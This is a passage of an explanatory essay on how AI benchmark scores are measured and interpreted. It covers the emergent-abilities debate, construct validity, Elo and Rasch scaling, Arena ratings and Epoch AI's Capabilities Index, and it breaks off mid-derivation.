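Astra scored 98% on one mathematics benchmark and 3% on another. The 3% comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of 652 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and asked models to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. Scores on a benchmark of unsolved problems start near zero by design, because it excludes anything that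 people or earlier models had already solved. Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but neither measures how far AI has come in mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the test. On its launch day, Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's neutral harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use the second harness.

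The 37-point difference shows that the software around a model can greatly change what it achieves. If capability means what the whole system can do, Astra with one harness is a different system from Astra with the other. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because otherwise a gain in the software would count as a gain in the model. But 62.7% still depends on which puzzles the designers happened to build, and 99.9% is at the ceiling, where further improvement can't show up.

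The number of actions Astra needed has more room to improve. On average, it took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, according to Live Science. This ratio is valid for actions, but taking about half as many doesn't mean Astra is twice as good at learning.

### Are sudden abilities real?

The longest dispute about the shape of benchmark curves concerns "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On an arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, models did no better than guessing until Google's PaLM, trained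 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted such abilities. If they are right, dangerous abilities might also arrive without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of metric could produce these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and the test gives credit only for an exact match. An answer of L tokens is then correct with probability pᴸ. For answers of 20 tokens, this gives:

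| Per-token accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong tokens | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exact matches | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If these are four successive models, per-token accuracy rises by 10, 5 and 4 percentage points, so progress seems to slow down. But the exact-match rate rises by about 11, 24 and 46 points, so progress seems to accelerate. Both measures rank the models in the same order, because each is an increasing function of the other. The exact-match rate also has a floor effect, because the weakest model would have a 56% chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test.

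Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matches.

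"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible signs of emergence, meaning a sudden jump in score as models get larger. In a hand-made list of claimed cases, over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the option the model thinks most likely. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's stated probabilities.

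In the last experiment in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", the researchers deliberately produced a sudden jump in scores. They trained small networks to reconstruct images and counted an image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff. As network size increased, the average error fell smoothly, but the success rate rose sharply. The paper doesn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones come from the analysis.

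Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that prediction loss, which depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer, was already improving while scores were still near chance. But they considered exact matching an incomplete explanation for jumps in scores, since jumps also occur on classification tasks that need no long answer.

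The smooth metric has a flaw too, because it can treat a large error as a small one. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that if a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, it is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues put accuracy on a logarithmic axis in some charts, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

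These are good objections to token edit distance, but they don't show that exact match is the right axis. Token edit distance gives a smooth curve because it is roughly proportional to the per-token error rate, and nobody has shown that this rate is the unit of arithmetic ability. Someone adding up an invoice cares only whether the total is right. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. The claim that an ability appeared suddenly is about the size of gaps, so it needs an interval scale, as does the claim that progress is accelerating.

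Several later studies looked for jumps that don't depend on one metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three improved sharply once training loss fell below a certain value. Agreement among three metrics is better evidence of a jump than a result on one, but Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, whereas Wei and colleagues had used compute, and changing the horizontal axis can also change a curve's shape.

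Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that chance was part of the problem, because researchers usually train only one model of each size. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of models that scored above 20% rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise by chance.

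The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues retrained a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, with questions from the knowledge test MMLU making up 10% of the data. One group scored near zero because it had failed to learn the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. An increasing transformation of the scores could change the distance between the groups but not the number of models in each, so the share of successful training runs is a more robust measure than the height of the jump.

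The wider evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe two studies. In one, Sun and Wang analysed sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. In the other, by Gu and colleagues, sudden gains in factual knowledge also appeared in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports finding abrupt changes inside the models using continuous measures. Such a change would explain why an ability appears, but we would still need a scale to say how large the gain was.

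### From a score to what we care about

Even a perfect measure of the tasks in a test may be a poor measure of anything else. Psychologists call the relevant property construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing people use it to make claims about. Gregory Lewis uses it to explain why benchmark scores support claims about order much better than claims about size. His argument has four premises:

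1. To say anything beyond the test itself, a score must track the skill that the test is supposed to measure.
2. That skill must in turn track what we care about, such as usefulness in research or general capability.
3. For a claim about order, both links can be loose. If higher scores tend to go with more skill, and more skill with more of what we care about, a higher score is evidence of a better model.
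4. For a claim about size, both links must be nearly exact. A bend in either can turn equal gaps in the score into unequal gaps in what we care about.

Since benchmarks of AI rarely have links that tight, he concludes that their scores are mostly good for ranking.

The third premise needs some care. Suppose both links have a correlation of 0.8 and their errors are unrelated. Then the correlation between the score and what we care about is 0.64. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the better one about 72% of the time. If the errors are related, a higher score may even indicate a worse model, because two correlations of 0.6 are compatible with an overall correlation of −0.28. This could happen if companies trained models for the test in ways that made them worse at practical work. The overall correlation is guaranteed to be positive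 only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1.

Which model ranks higher can also depend on which abilities we choose to measure. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version restricted to software engineering.

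The fourth premise is stronger. If skill is a function g of the score s, and what we care about is a function h of skill, then equal gaps in the score represent equal gaps in what we care about only if h(g(s)) is a straight line. If g and h are both curved, the curves could cancel out, but only by coincidence. A high correlation between the score and what we care about does not guarantee a straight line, as with Axis A and Axis B.

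A stopwatch measures how long someone takes to run 100 metres, which is very nearly what we mean by how fast they sprint. A person who takes 20 seconds is half as fast as one who takes 10. Even with such a direct measure, we have to choose between time and speed before comparing improvements. Someone who goes from 20 seconds to 15 and then to 10 takes 5 seconds off their time at each step, but their speed rises by 1.7 metres per second and then by 3.3.

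We can measure a footballer's sprint speed precisely, but speed is only one part of being a good footballer. For ball control or vision, it is doubtful how well a test measures even that one skill. We can still rank an all-time great above an ordinary professional, and the professional above a child in the playground. But the size of the gaps depends on what we measure. The great player may win ten times as many titles as the ordinary professional without running ten times as fast. Most AI benchmarks are like these football tests, because people use them to make claims about something broader than the test.

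Vaintrob is less worried about measures with natural units. Some estimate real-world quantities directly, such as the profit an AI agent makes, how much faster people finish a job with AI help, or METR's time horizons. Others use units specific to an activity, such as Elo ratings in games or Brier scores for forecasts. She warns that this second group is further from what we care about. Natural units tie a number more closely to the thing measured, but not to capability in general. An agent's profit could double because its competitors left the market, even if the agent became no more capable.

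She also makes an exception for benchmarks whose designers choose tasks by a clear principle. Her example is GDPval, which she understands as an attempt to take a representative sample of knowledge work and compare AI's results with those of human workers in blind tests. If a sample were representative and each task were weighted by the hours people spend on tasks like it, a rise from 10% to 20% would cover as many hours of work as a rise from 80% to 90%, even if the second rise took a much larger improvement in the model.

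## Win odds and the Rasch model

In a game, we can judge players by how often they win, but a raw win rate depends on the opponents, just as a benchmark score depends on the tasks. Opponents have results too, so we can estimate how strong they are and allow for it.

The standard method comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each player a positive number s, called strength, and assumes that

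P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds that A beats B (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are s_A / s_B, the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 three times for every loss. We can check this assumption because it implies that odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, A's odds against C should be 6 to 1, so A should win about 86% of their games.

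Strength is a ratio scale of winning odds. Multiplying every strength by ten changes no prediction, so the unit is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every strength does change predictions, because odds of 6 to 2 become 7 to 3. A strength of zero means losing to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent.

Arpad Elo's rating system for chess uses the logarithm of strength, R = 400 · log₁₀(s) + a constant, which gives

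P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 400-point lead in Elo rating means odds of 10 to 1, and a 120-point lead means about 2 to 1, whoever the players are. The zero point and the number 400 are conventions, so Elo ratings form an interval scale. A player rated 2800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1400, but the 1,400-point difference implies odds of about 3,200 to 1.

After each game, the system adds K(S − E) to a player's rating, where S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the result the formula predicted, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K at 20, a player earns 10 points for beating an equally rated opponent and 18 for beating someone rated 400 points higher.

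Suppose each year's chess program beats last year's at odds of 2 to 1. Elo ratings then rise by a steady 120 points a year while strength doubles every year, so we face the same choice as between Axis A and Axis B. Like conjoint measurement, win odds can show a change of pace but not which of the two scales to call capability.

### Treating each task as an opponent

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published his model of test results in 1960. We can derive it from the Bradley–Terry model by letting each test-taker play against the tasks. A correct answer is a win for the test-taker, and a wrong one is a win for the task. If we write the test-taker's strength as e^θ and the task's as e^δ, then

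P(correct) = e^θ / (e^θ + e^δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

In the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of the odds of success is θ − δ, where θ is ability and δ is difficulty. This difference is measured in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, and is equivalent to about 174 Elo points.

Suppose two AI models take the same set of equally difficult tasks, and one scores 33% while the other scores 50%. Their odds of success are 1 to 2 and 1 to 1, which differ by a factor of 2. That is 0.69 logits, or about 120 Elo points. Further steps of the same size look like this:

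| Odds of success | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 | 8:1 | 16:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

The gains in the score shrink from 17 percentage points to 5, although every step doubles the odds.

This conversion works only if the tasks are equally difficult. If half of them are instead 2 logits below the 50% model's ability and half are 2 logits above it, that model solves 88% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones. A model that scores 33% overall then solves about 64% of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones, which puts it 1.44 logits lower rather than the 0.69 that the conversion gives. To measure the gap correctly, an evaluator has to estimate each task's difficulty from the individual answers.

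The estimates become very unstable near a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. If the problems were equally difficult, its odds would be 42 to 1, but if it had solved one fewer, they would be about 20 to 1. That single problem would count for about as much as a rise in score from 33% to 50%. A perfect score gives infinite odds, which is why Perline and colleagues left eight people with perfect scores out of their parole analysis.

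### Comparisons that don't depend on the test

Rasch wanted comparisons between people to come out the same whichever items they had taken, and he called this property specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo show how his model provides it. On an item of difficulty δ, test-takers with abilities θᵢ and θₖ have odds of success e^(θᵢ − δ) and e^(θₖ − δ). Dividing the first by the second cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θᵢ − θₖ). So if one AI model has twice another's odds of success on an easy task, it also has twice the other's odds on a hard one.

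We can compare difficulties in the same way. If two tasks differ in difficulty by 1.1 logits and a model solves exactly one of them, it will be the easier one three times out of four, whether the model is weak or strong. The Rasch model also implies that knowing which tasks a model solved adds no information about its ability beyond the number it solved.

All this requires every item to have the same discrimination, meaning that success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. Suppose instead that the log-odds of success are a(θ − δ), where the slope a varies between items. The next table shows two models on two tasks, both of difficulty 0.

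| | Task X (slope 2) | Task Y (slope ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability −1) | 12% | 38% |
| Model B (ability +1) | 88% | 62% |

Model B's odds are 55 times Model A's on task X but only 2.7 times Model A's on task Y, so no single odds ratio describes how much better Model B is. Task X is harder than task Y for Model A but easier for Model B, which violates single cancellation, one of the conditions for additive conjoint measurement.

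Guessing causes a similar problem. On a question with four options, random guessing gives a model 1:3 odds of being correct. Suppose a model's odds of solving a question double from 1:8 to 1:4, and it guesses at random when it can't solve one. Its score rises from 33% to 40%, so its odds of being correct rise by only a third.

### Is the Rasch model a form of conjoint measurement?

Perline and colleagues described the Rasch model as a practical way to do conjoint measurement, because it also puts people and items on interval scales with a common unit.

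Perline and colleagues checked the common unit by comparing the Rasch estimates with those from their computer search for the most additive scale. If abilities and difficulties share a unit, the same multiplier should convert one set of estimates into the other for both. The multipliers were 0.93 and 0.92 for the Danish recruits, but 0.86 and 0.72 for the parole data, which they attributed to the model's poor fit. The parole data had passed an overall test of fit, yet the difficulties of six of the nine items were unstable when they compared people with low and high scores. Data can therefore fit the model well on average and still lack specific objectivity.

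Andrew Kyngdon, a psychometrician, rejected the identification of the Rasch model with conjoint measurement in 2008. Conjoint measurement starts from an observable order and proves that numbers can represent it, whereas the Rasch model starts with unobserved probabilities, which are already numbers, and assumes that they have the right structure. Like Michell, Kyngdon wanted researchers to test the conjoint conditions directly. His objection is weaker when researchers check whether item difficulties stay the same across groups, as Perline and colleagues did.

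Michell raised a stranger problem, known as the Rasch paradox. Less error makes most measurements more precise, but removing all chance error would leave the Rasch model unable to measure the size of a gap in ability. The model estimates that size from how often the weaker person succeeds where the stronger one fails. Without chance errors, everyone would solve all the items below their ability and none above it, so the results would show only the order of people and items.

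The paradox is harmless in chess, where a rating is supposed to predict how often the weaker player wins, but it is much less obvious why the frequency of slips should define the unit of ability in mathematics. Truong and Koyejo add that AI models often give the same answer every time when their developers turn off random sampling. Each model's success rate on a single task is then 0 or 1, and the odds can only describe its results across many similar tasks.

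### How well language models fit

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the Rasch model and a version with varying slopes to the answers of about 100 open language models. They divided the questions, which were school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in 7, into 53 sets, and the version with varying slopes fitted better in every set. This is weak evidence against the Rasch model, which is the special case where all slopes are equal, because a more flexible model nearly always fits the same data at least as well.

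In a second, more informative check, Dhar and colleagues randomly split the language models into two halves and estimated the slopes of the mathematics problems separately in each. If the slopes differed only by chance, the two sets of estimates should be uncorrelated, but their correlation was about 0.61. Some problems therefore seem to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

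However, the slopes of the same mathematics problems in two different languages had an average correlation of only 0.10, compared with about 0.5 for the difficulties. How sharply a question discriminates seems to depend more on its wording than on its mathematics. Depending on the language, 34% to 63% of the problems tested were also significantly easier or harder than in English, even after allowing for some languages being harder overall.

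Other results contradict both versions of the model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Two of the language models had total scores only 14 correct answers apart, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two equally able language models would differ on about 2,800 items if each independently had a 56% chance of solving each one.

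The pattern of the disagreements is a bigger problem. On a yes-or-no task called Web of Lies, the language model BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "No". Another language model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. No single scale of ability can produce this, with or without varying slopes, because a more able model should do at least as well on every item. Luo and colleagues then added a term to the Rasch model that lets each language model do better or worse on particular groups of items. In a sample of 100 language models, this improved predictions of held-out answers, even after allowing for differences between tasks and each model's tendency to favour certain answers.

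Researchers disagree about what to do with items that don't fit the Rasch model. According to Truong and Koyejo, Rasch's followers treat the model as a requirement and discard these items because they measure something else, while other users of item response theory keep them and give each its own slope. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the first approach to find faulty questions. Under the Rasch model, AI models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other right, so a question that breaks this pattern may have a wrong answer key.

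That is a good way to find questions worth rechecking. But if designers delete every question that doesn't fit, they get equal units only for the questions that remain, which may cover less of the subject. This would matter less if language models differed along one main dimension. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesises that they do, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma are clear exceptions, but they are open models, and frontier models may behave more consistently.

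### Draws, luck and cycles

Even in games, win odds don't always match what people mean by skill. Lewis points out that the best chess engines never lose to a human, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess, as their win odds would imply. Much of their dominance comes from never making a clear mistake, which is only part of playing well.

When two such engines meet from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw. Suppose the better one wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the other 98. It scores 51%, which puts it 7 Elo points ahead. If we counted only decisive games, its odds of winning would be infinite, because it lost none. To avoid so many draws, tournament organisers start engines from unbalanced positions, where one side begins with an advantage. If the better engine scores 60% from those positions, it is 70 points ahead. The Elo gap between the same two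 engines therefore depends on which starting positions the organisers choose.

The format of a contest can change the unit too. A player who wins two-thirds of single games wins 74% of best-of-three matches, so a 120-point lead in single games becomes a 182-point lead in matches. Doubling the single-game odds again adds another 192 points in matches. The steps remain nearly equal, so claims about a steady pace still hold when the format changes, but a player who is "twice as strong" by single-game odds is nearly three times as strong by match odds.

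Luck is a bigger problem. If a coin toss decides half the rounds of a game and skill decides the rest, even a perfect player wins only 75% of the time, so no lead can exceed 191 Elo points. The odds also no longer multiply as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, which is above the 75% limit.

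In some games, results can also be circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at odds of 2 to 1, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating. It then predicts even odds for every pair, when the actual odds are 2 to 1.

### What Arena ratings reflect

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, applies this method to language models. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the votes determine ratings on an Elo-like scale. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed measuring attitudes through paired comparisons like these. His model assumed a normal curve instead of the logistic curve in Bradley and Terry's. If A beats B and B beats C in 90% of comparisons, A should beat C in 99.5% on the normal curve and 98.8% on the logistic one, so it would take a great many votes to tell which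 curve fits better.

Truong and Koyejo use Arena data that cover 179 models and 3,779 distinct pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairs. For the other pairs, the ratings depend on the assumption that odds multiply from one comparison to the next.

Truong and Koyejo ask what the ratings measure, since users may prefer an answer for its accuracy, helpfulness or style, and the votes alone don't show which. If a friendlier tone multiplied a model's odds of winning by 1.5 against every opponent, its rating would rise by 70 points, just as it would if better answers had raised the odds by the same factor. They also ask whether ratings depend on who votes and which questions people submit, and whether ratings shift as new models join.

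The choice of questions affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose a new model beats an old one 4 to 1 on questions that only a good model can answer well, a lead of 241 points. If half of users' questions are so easy that both models answer them equally well, votes on those questions will split evenly. The new model then wins 65% of all votes, and its lead falls to 108 points. As models improve, more everyday questions become this easy, so the gaps between successive models on Arena could shrink even if progress on hard questions were steady.

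### Answering questions and knowing the subject

Win odds work best when winning is what we want to measure. Being good at chess is very nearly the same as being likely to win at chess, but few uses of AI are contests of this kind. Lewis gives the example of a model that beats another on coding problems 99.9% of the time. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't mean it is 1,000 times better at coding.

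The same limit applies to a benchmark that fits the Rasch model perfectly. Its logits would be equal units of success at answering its questions, but they might not be equal units of skill in the subject. The relation between success and skill is the second link in Lewis's argument about benchmark scores, and it could still be nonlinear. Suppose two such benchmarks tested mathematics, one with short calculations and the other with proofs. Three successive models might gain 1, 1 and 1 logits on the first and 0.5, 1 and 2 on the second. Progress would be steady at calculation and accelerating at proof, and we couldn't tell from either benchmark how fast the models were improving at mathematics.

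## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Even a benchmark that fitted the Rasch model perfectly could only separate models that score between its floor and its ceiling. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A chart that covers several years of progress therefore has to combine easy benchmarks with hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes a way to do this, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index (ECI).

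### Joining benchmarks through shared models

The method treats a whole benchmark as a single item and predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Psychometricians call this the two-parameter model, because each item has both a difficulty and a slope. If every slope were 1, it would be the Rasch model. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, since a small increase in capability then takes a model from solving few of them to solving most of them.

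Here is how the method can compare models that never took the same test.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | not tested |
| Model B | 50% | 12% |
| Model C | 73% | 50% |
| Model D | not tested | 88% |

On the easy benchmark, the scores of Models A, B and C have log-odds of −1, 0 and 1. If we give that benchmark a slope of 1, the models are spaced one unit apart. On the hard benchmark, B and C are 2 logits apart, so its slope must be 2 to keep them one unit apart. Model D is another 2 logits above C, which puts it one unit above C and three units above A. We can compare A with D only because B and C took both tests and scored in the middle range.

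Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty for large values. This penalty, called regularization, discourages extreme estimates where data are sparse. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force capability to rise in a straight line over time.

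The scores alone don't determine unique values for C, D and α. If C = 2, D = 1 and α = 3, the curve's input, α(C − D), is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. Adding 10 to both C and D leaves it at 3, and so does halving C and D while doubling α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

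Once we accept the formula, we can change C only by shifting and rescaling it, which are the changes an interval scale allows. That isn't enough to show that C is an interval scale, because whether capability has equal units depends on our reasons for accepting the formula.

### The index today

The ECI started with nearly 40 benchmarks and later had 41. It now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI said at launch that METR's time horizons were not among the inputs. They are now, so agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizons is no longer fully independent evidence.

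Before fitting the model, Epoch AI adjusts some scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it counts the 25% expected from guessing as zero, so a score of 70% becomes 60%. It also corrects for known faults in benchmarks. For the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, it assumes that 40% of the problems were faulty and treats 60% as full marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on that version would count as 52%, a rise of almost 0.9 logits.

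Epoch AI's *Methodology* now describes a Bayesian fitting method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best estimate. It also accounts for scores falling closer to the prediction near 0% and 100% than in the middle. If a benchmark's scores typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points around 50%, the method assumes they miss by only about 4 points around 95%. Epoch AI only rates models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so it can't rate a new frontier model until it has results from four benchmarks that the model hasn't saturated.

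Finally, Epoch AI converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the scale in the 2025 paper equals roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points, close to the 14 that Epoch now reports. These are some of the models that set records, with 90% intervals from Epoch AI:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
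| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The two anchor models have no uncertainty interval because every other score is measured relative to them. Claude Fable 5's interval is more than 6 points wide, which is over five months of progress at 14 points a year. Its lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro is too small to show that it is the better model.

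### Averages hide the individual questions

Standard item response theory (IRT) uses the answer to each question, but for MMLU, a knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, Ho and colleagues used only each model's average score. They wanted to cover as many kinds of task as possible, and many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. They cite several question-level studies of language models, including *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), but none of these combines as many benchmarks over as wide a range of difficulty.

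Using averages makes the result depend on how people group the questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, the same answers would count twice. The ECI has no rule for what counts as one benchmark.

Averages can also distort the spacing between models. Suppose every question fits the Rasch model, with half the questions at difficulty −2 and half at +2. Five successive models have abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress is steady.

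| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 61% | 74% | 86% | 94% |
| Log-odds of the average | 0 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.83 | 2.74 |

The steps in the last row are 0.45, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.90. Anyone who fitted a single logistic curve to this benchmark alone would think progress had doubled in speed. The average follows a logistic curve only if the questions' difficulties happen to have a suitable distribution, and benchmark designers don't choose questions with that in mind.

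Question-level results can also show failures that averages hide. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma, the two language models that got opposite halves of Web of Lies right, scored 49% and 51% on it. A statistical model fitted to those averages would give them almost equal ability estimates.

Luo and colleagues could spot that pattern only because they had every answer, and Dhar and colleagues needed answers to individual questions to check whether the slopes were stable. If only a benchmark's average score is available, nobody can check whether its questions have a stable order of difficulty.

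Ho and colleagues consider a question-level version of their method a promising next step. It would remove the problems of packaging and mixed difficulties, but someone would still have to choose a curve for the individual questions, and that choice also affects the units.

### What a ten-point gain is supposed to mean

Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that "other things we care about" need not be linear in ECI points.

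In an older version of the index, MPT-30B, a model from 2023, had an ECI of 99 and solved 16% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Meta's LLaMA-33B had an ECI of 109 and solved 44%. Much higher up the scale, o1 had an ECI of 141 and solved 9% of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, while GPT-5 had 150 and solved 25%. The models in each pair are between 9 and 10 points apart in Epoch AI's data, so by Epoch's account, going from 16% to 44% on school problems is about as impressive as going from 9% to 25% on advanced mathematics.

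No single test can confirm this, because the weaker pair would score close to zero on FrontierMath and the stronger pair would score close to 100% on GSM8K. The comparison relies on a chain of models and benchmarks in between.

ECI points also lack the simple meaning of Rasch units, each of which multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 per ECI point. A 10-point gain therefore multiplies a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. So an ECI point would have no single value even if we defined capability as the odds of answering correctly.

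### The assumed curve sets the intervals

The link function is the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Ho and colleagues wanted scores to rise roughly in proportion to capability until a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard. They chose the logistic curve because it is a smooth version of that pattern, and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape over time and as training compute grows. These are sensible reasons to choose an S-shaped curve, but the logistic is only one of many.

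Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. The logistic curve places them at 0, 1 and 2, so the two steps are equal. Other curves give different answers:

| Assumed curve | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.65 |
| Normal curve | 0.91 |
| Logistic curve | 1.00 |
| Gompertz curve | 1.14 |

The Gompertz curve rises quickly from zero and approaches 100% slowly, so gains near 100% count for more. If the models appeared a year apart, progress would have slowed by a third on the straight line, stayed constant on the logistic curve and sped up by 14% on the Gompertz curve.

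A better fit to the data could be a reason to prefer one curve over the others, so Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with the straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The logistic version had an R² of 0.864, meaning it accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores, and the straight line had 0.868. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. The logistic curve did better on two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC. These penalise a model for having more parameters, but both versions have 253, so the penalty is the same. The two versions also performed similarly in cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts scores left out of the fit.

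The straight line and the logistic curve differ a lot near the floor and the ceiling. If we can't clearly tell them apart with this much data, telling the logistic curve from the normal curve would be even harder.

### Three scales with identical predictions

Even if researchers found a curve that predicted every score perfectly, they could still stretch the scale and bend the curve to match, as with any IRT model. Take any increasing function g and relabel every capability and difficulty:

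C′ = g(C) and D′ = g(D).

To predict a score, we undo the relabelling first:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(g⁻¹(C′_m) − g⁻¹(D′_b))).

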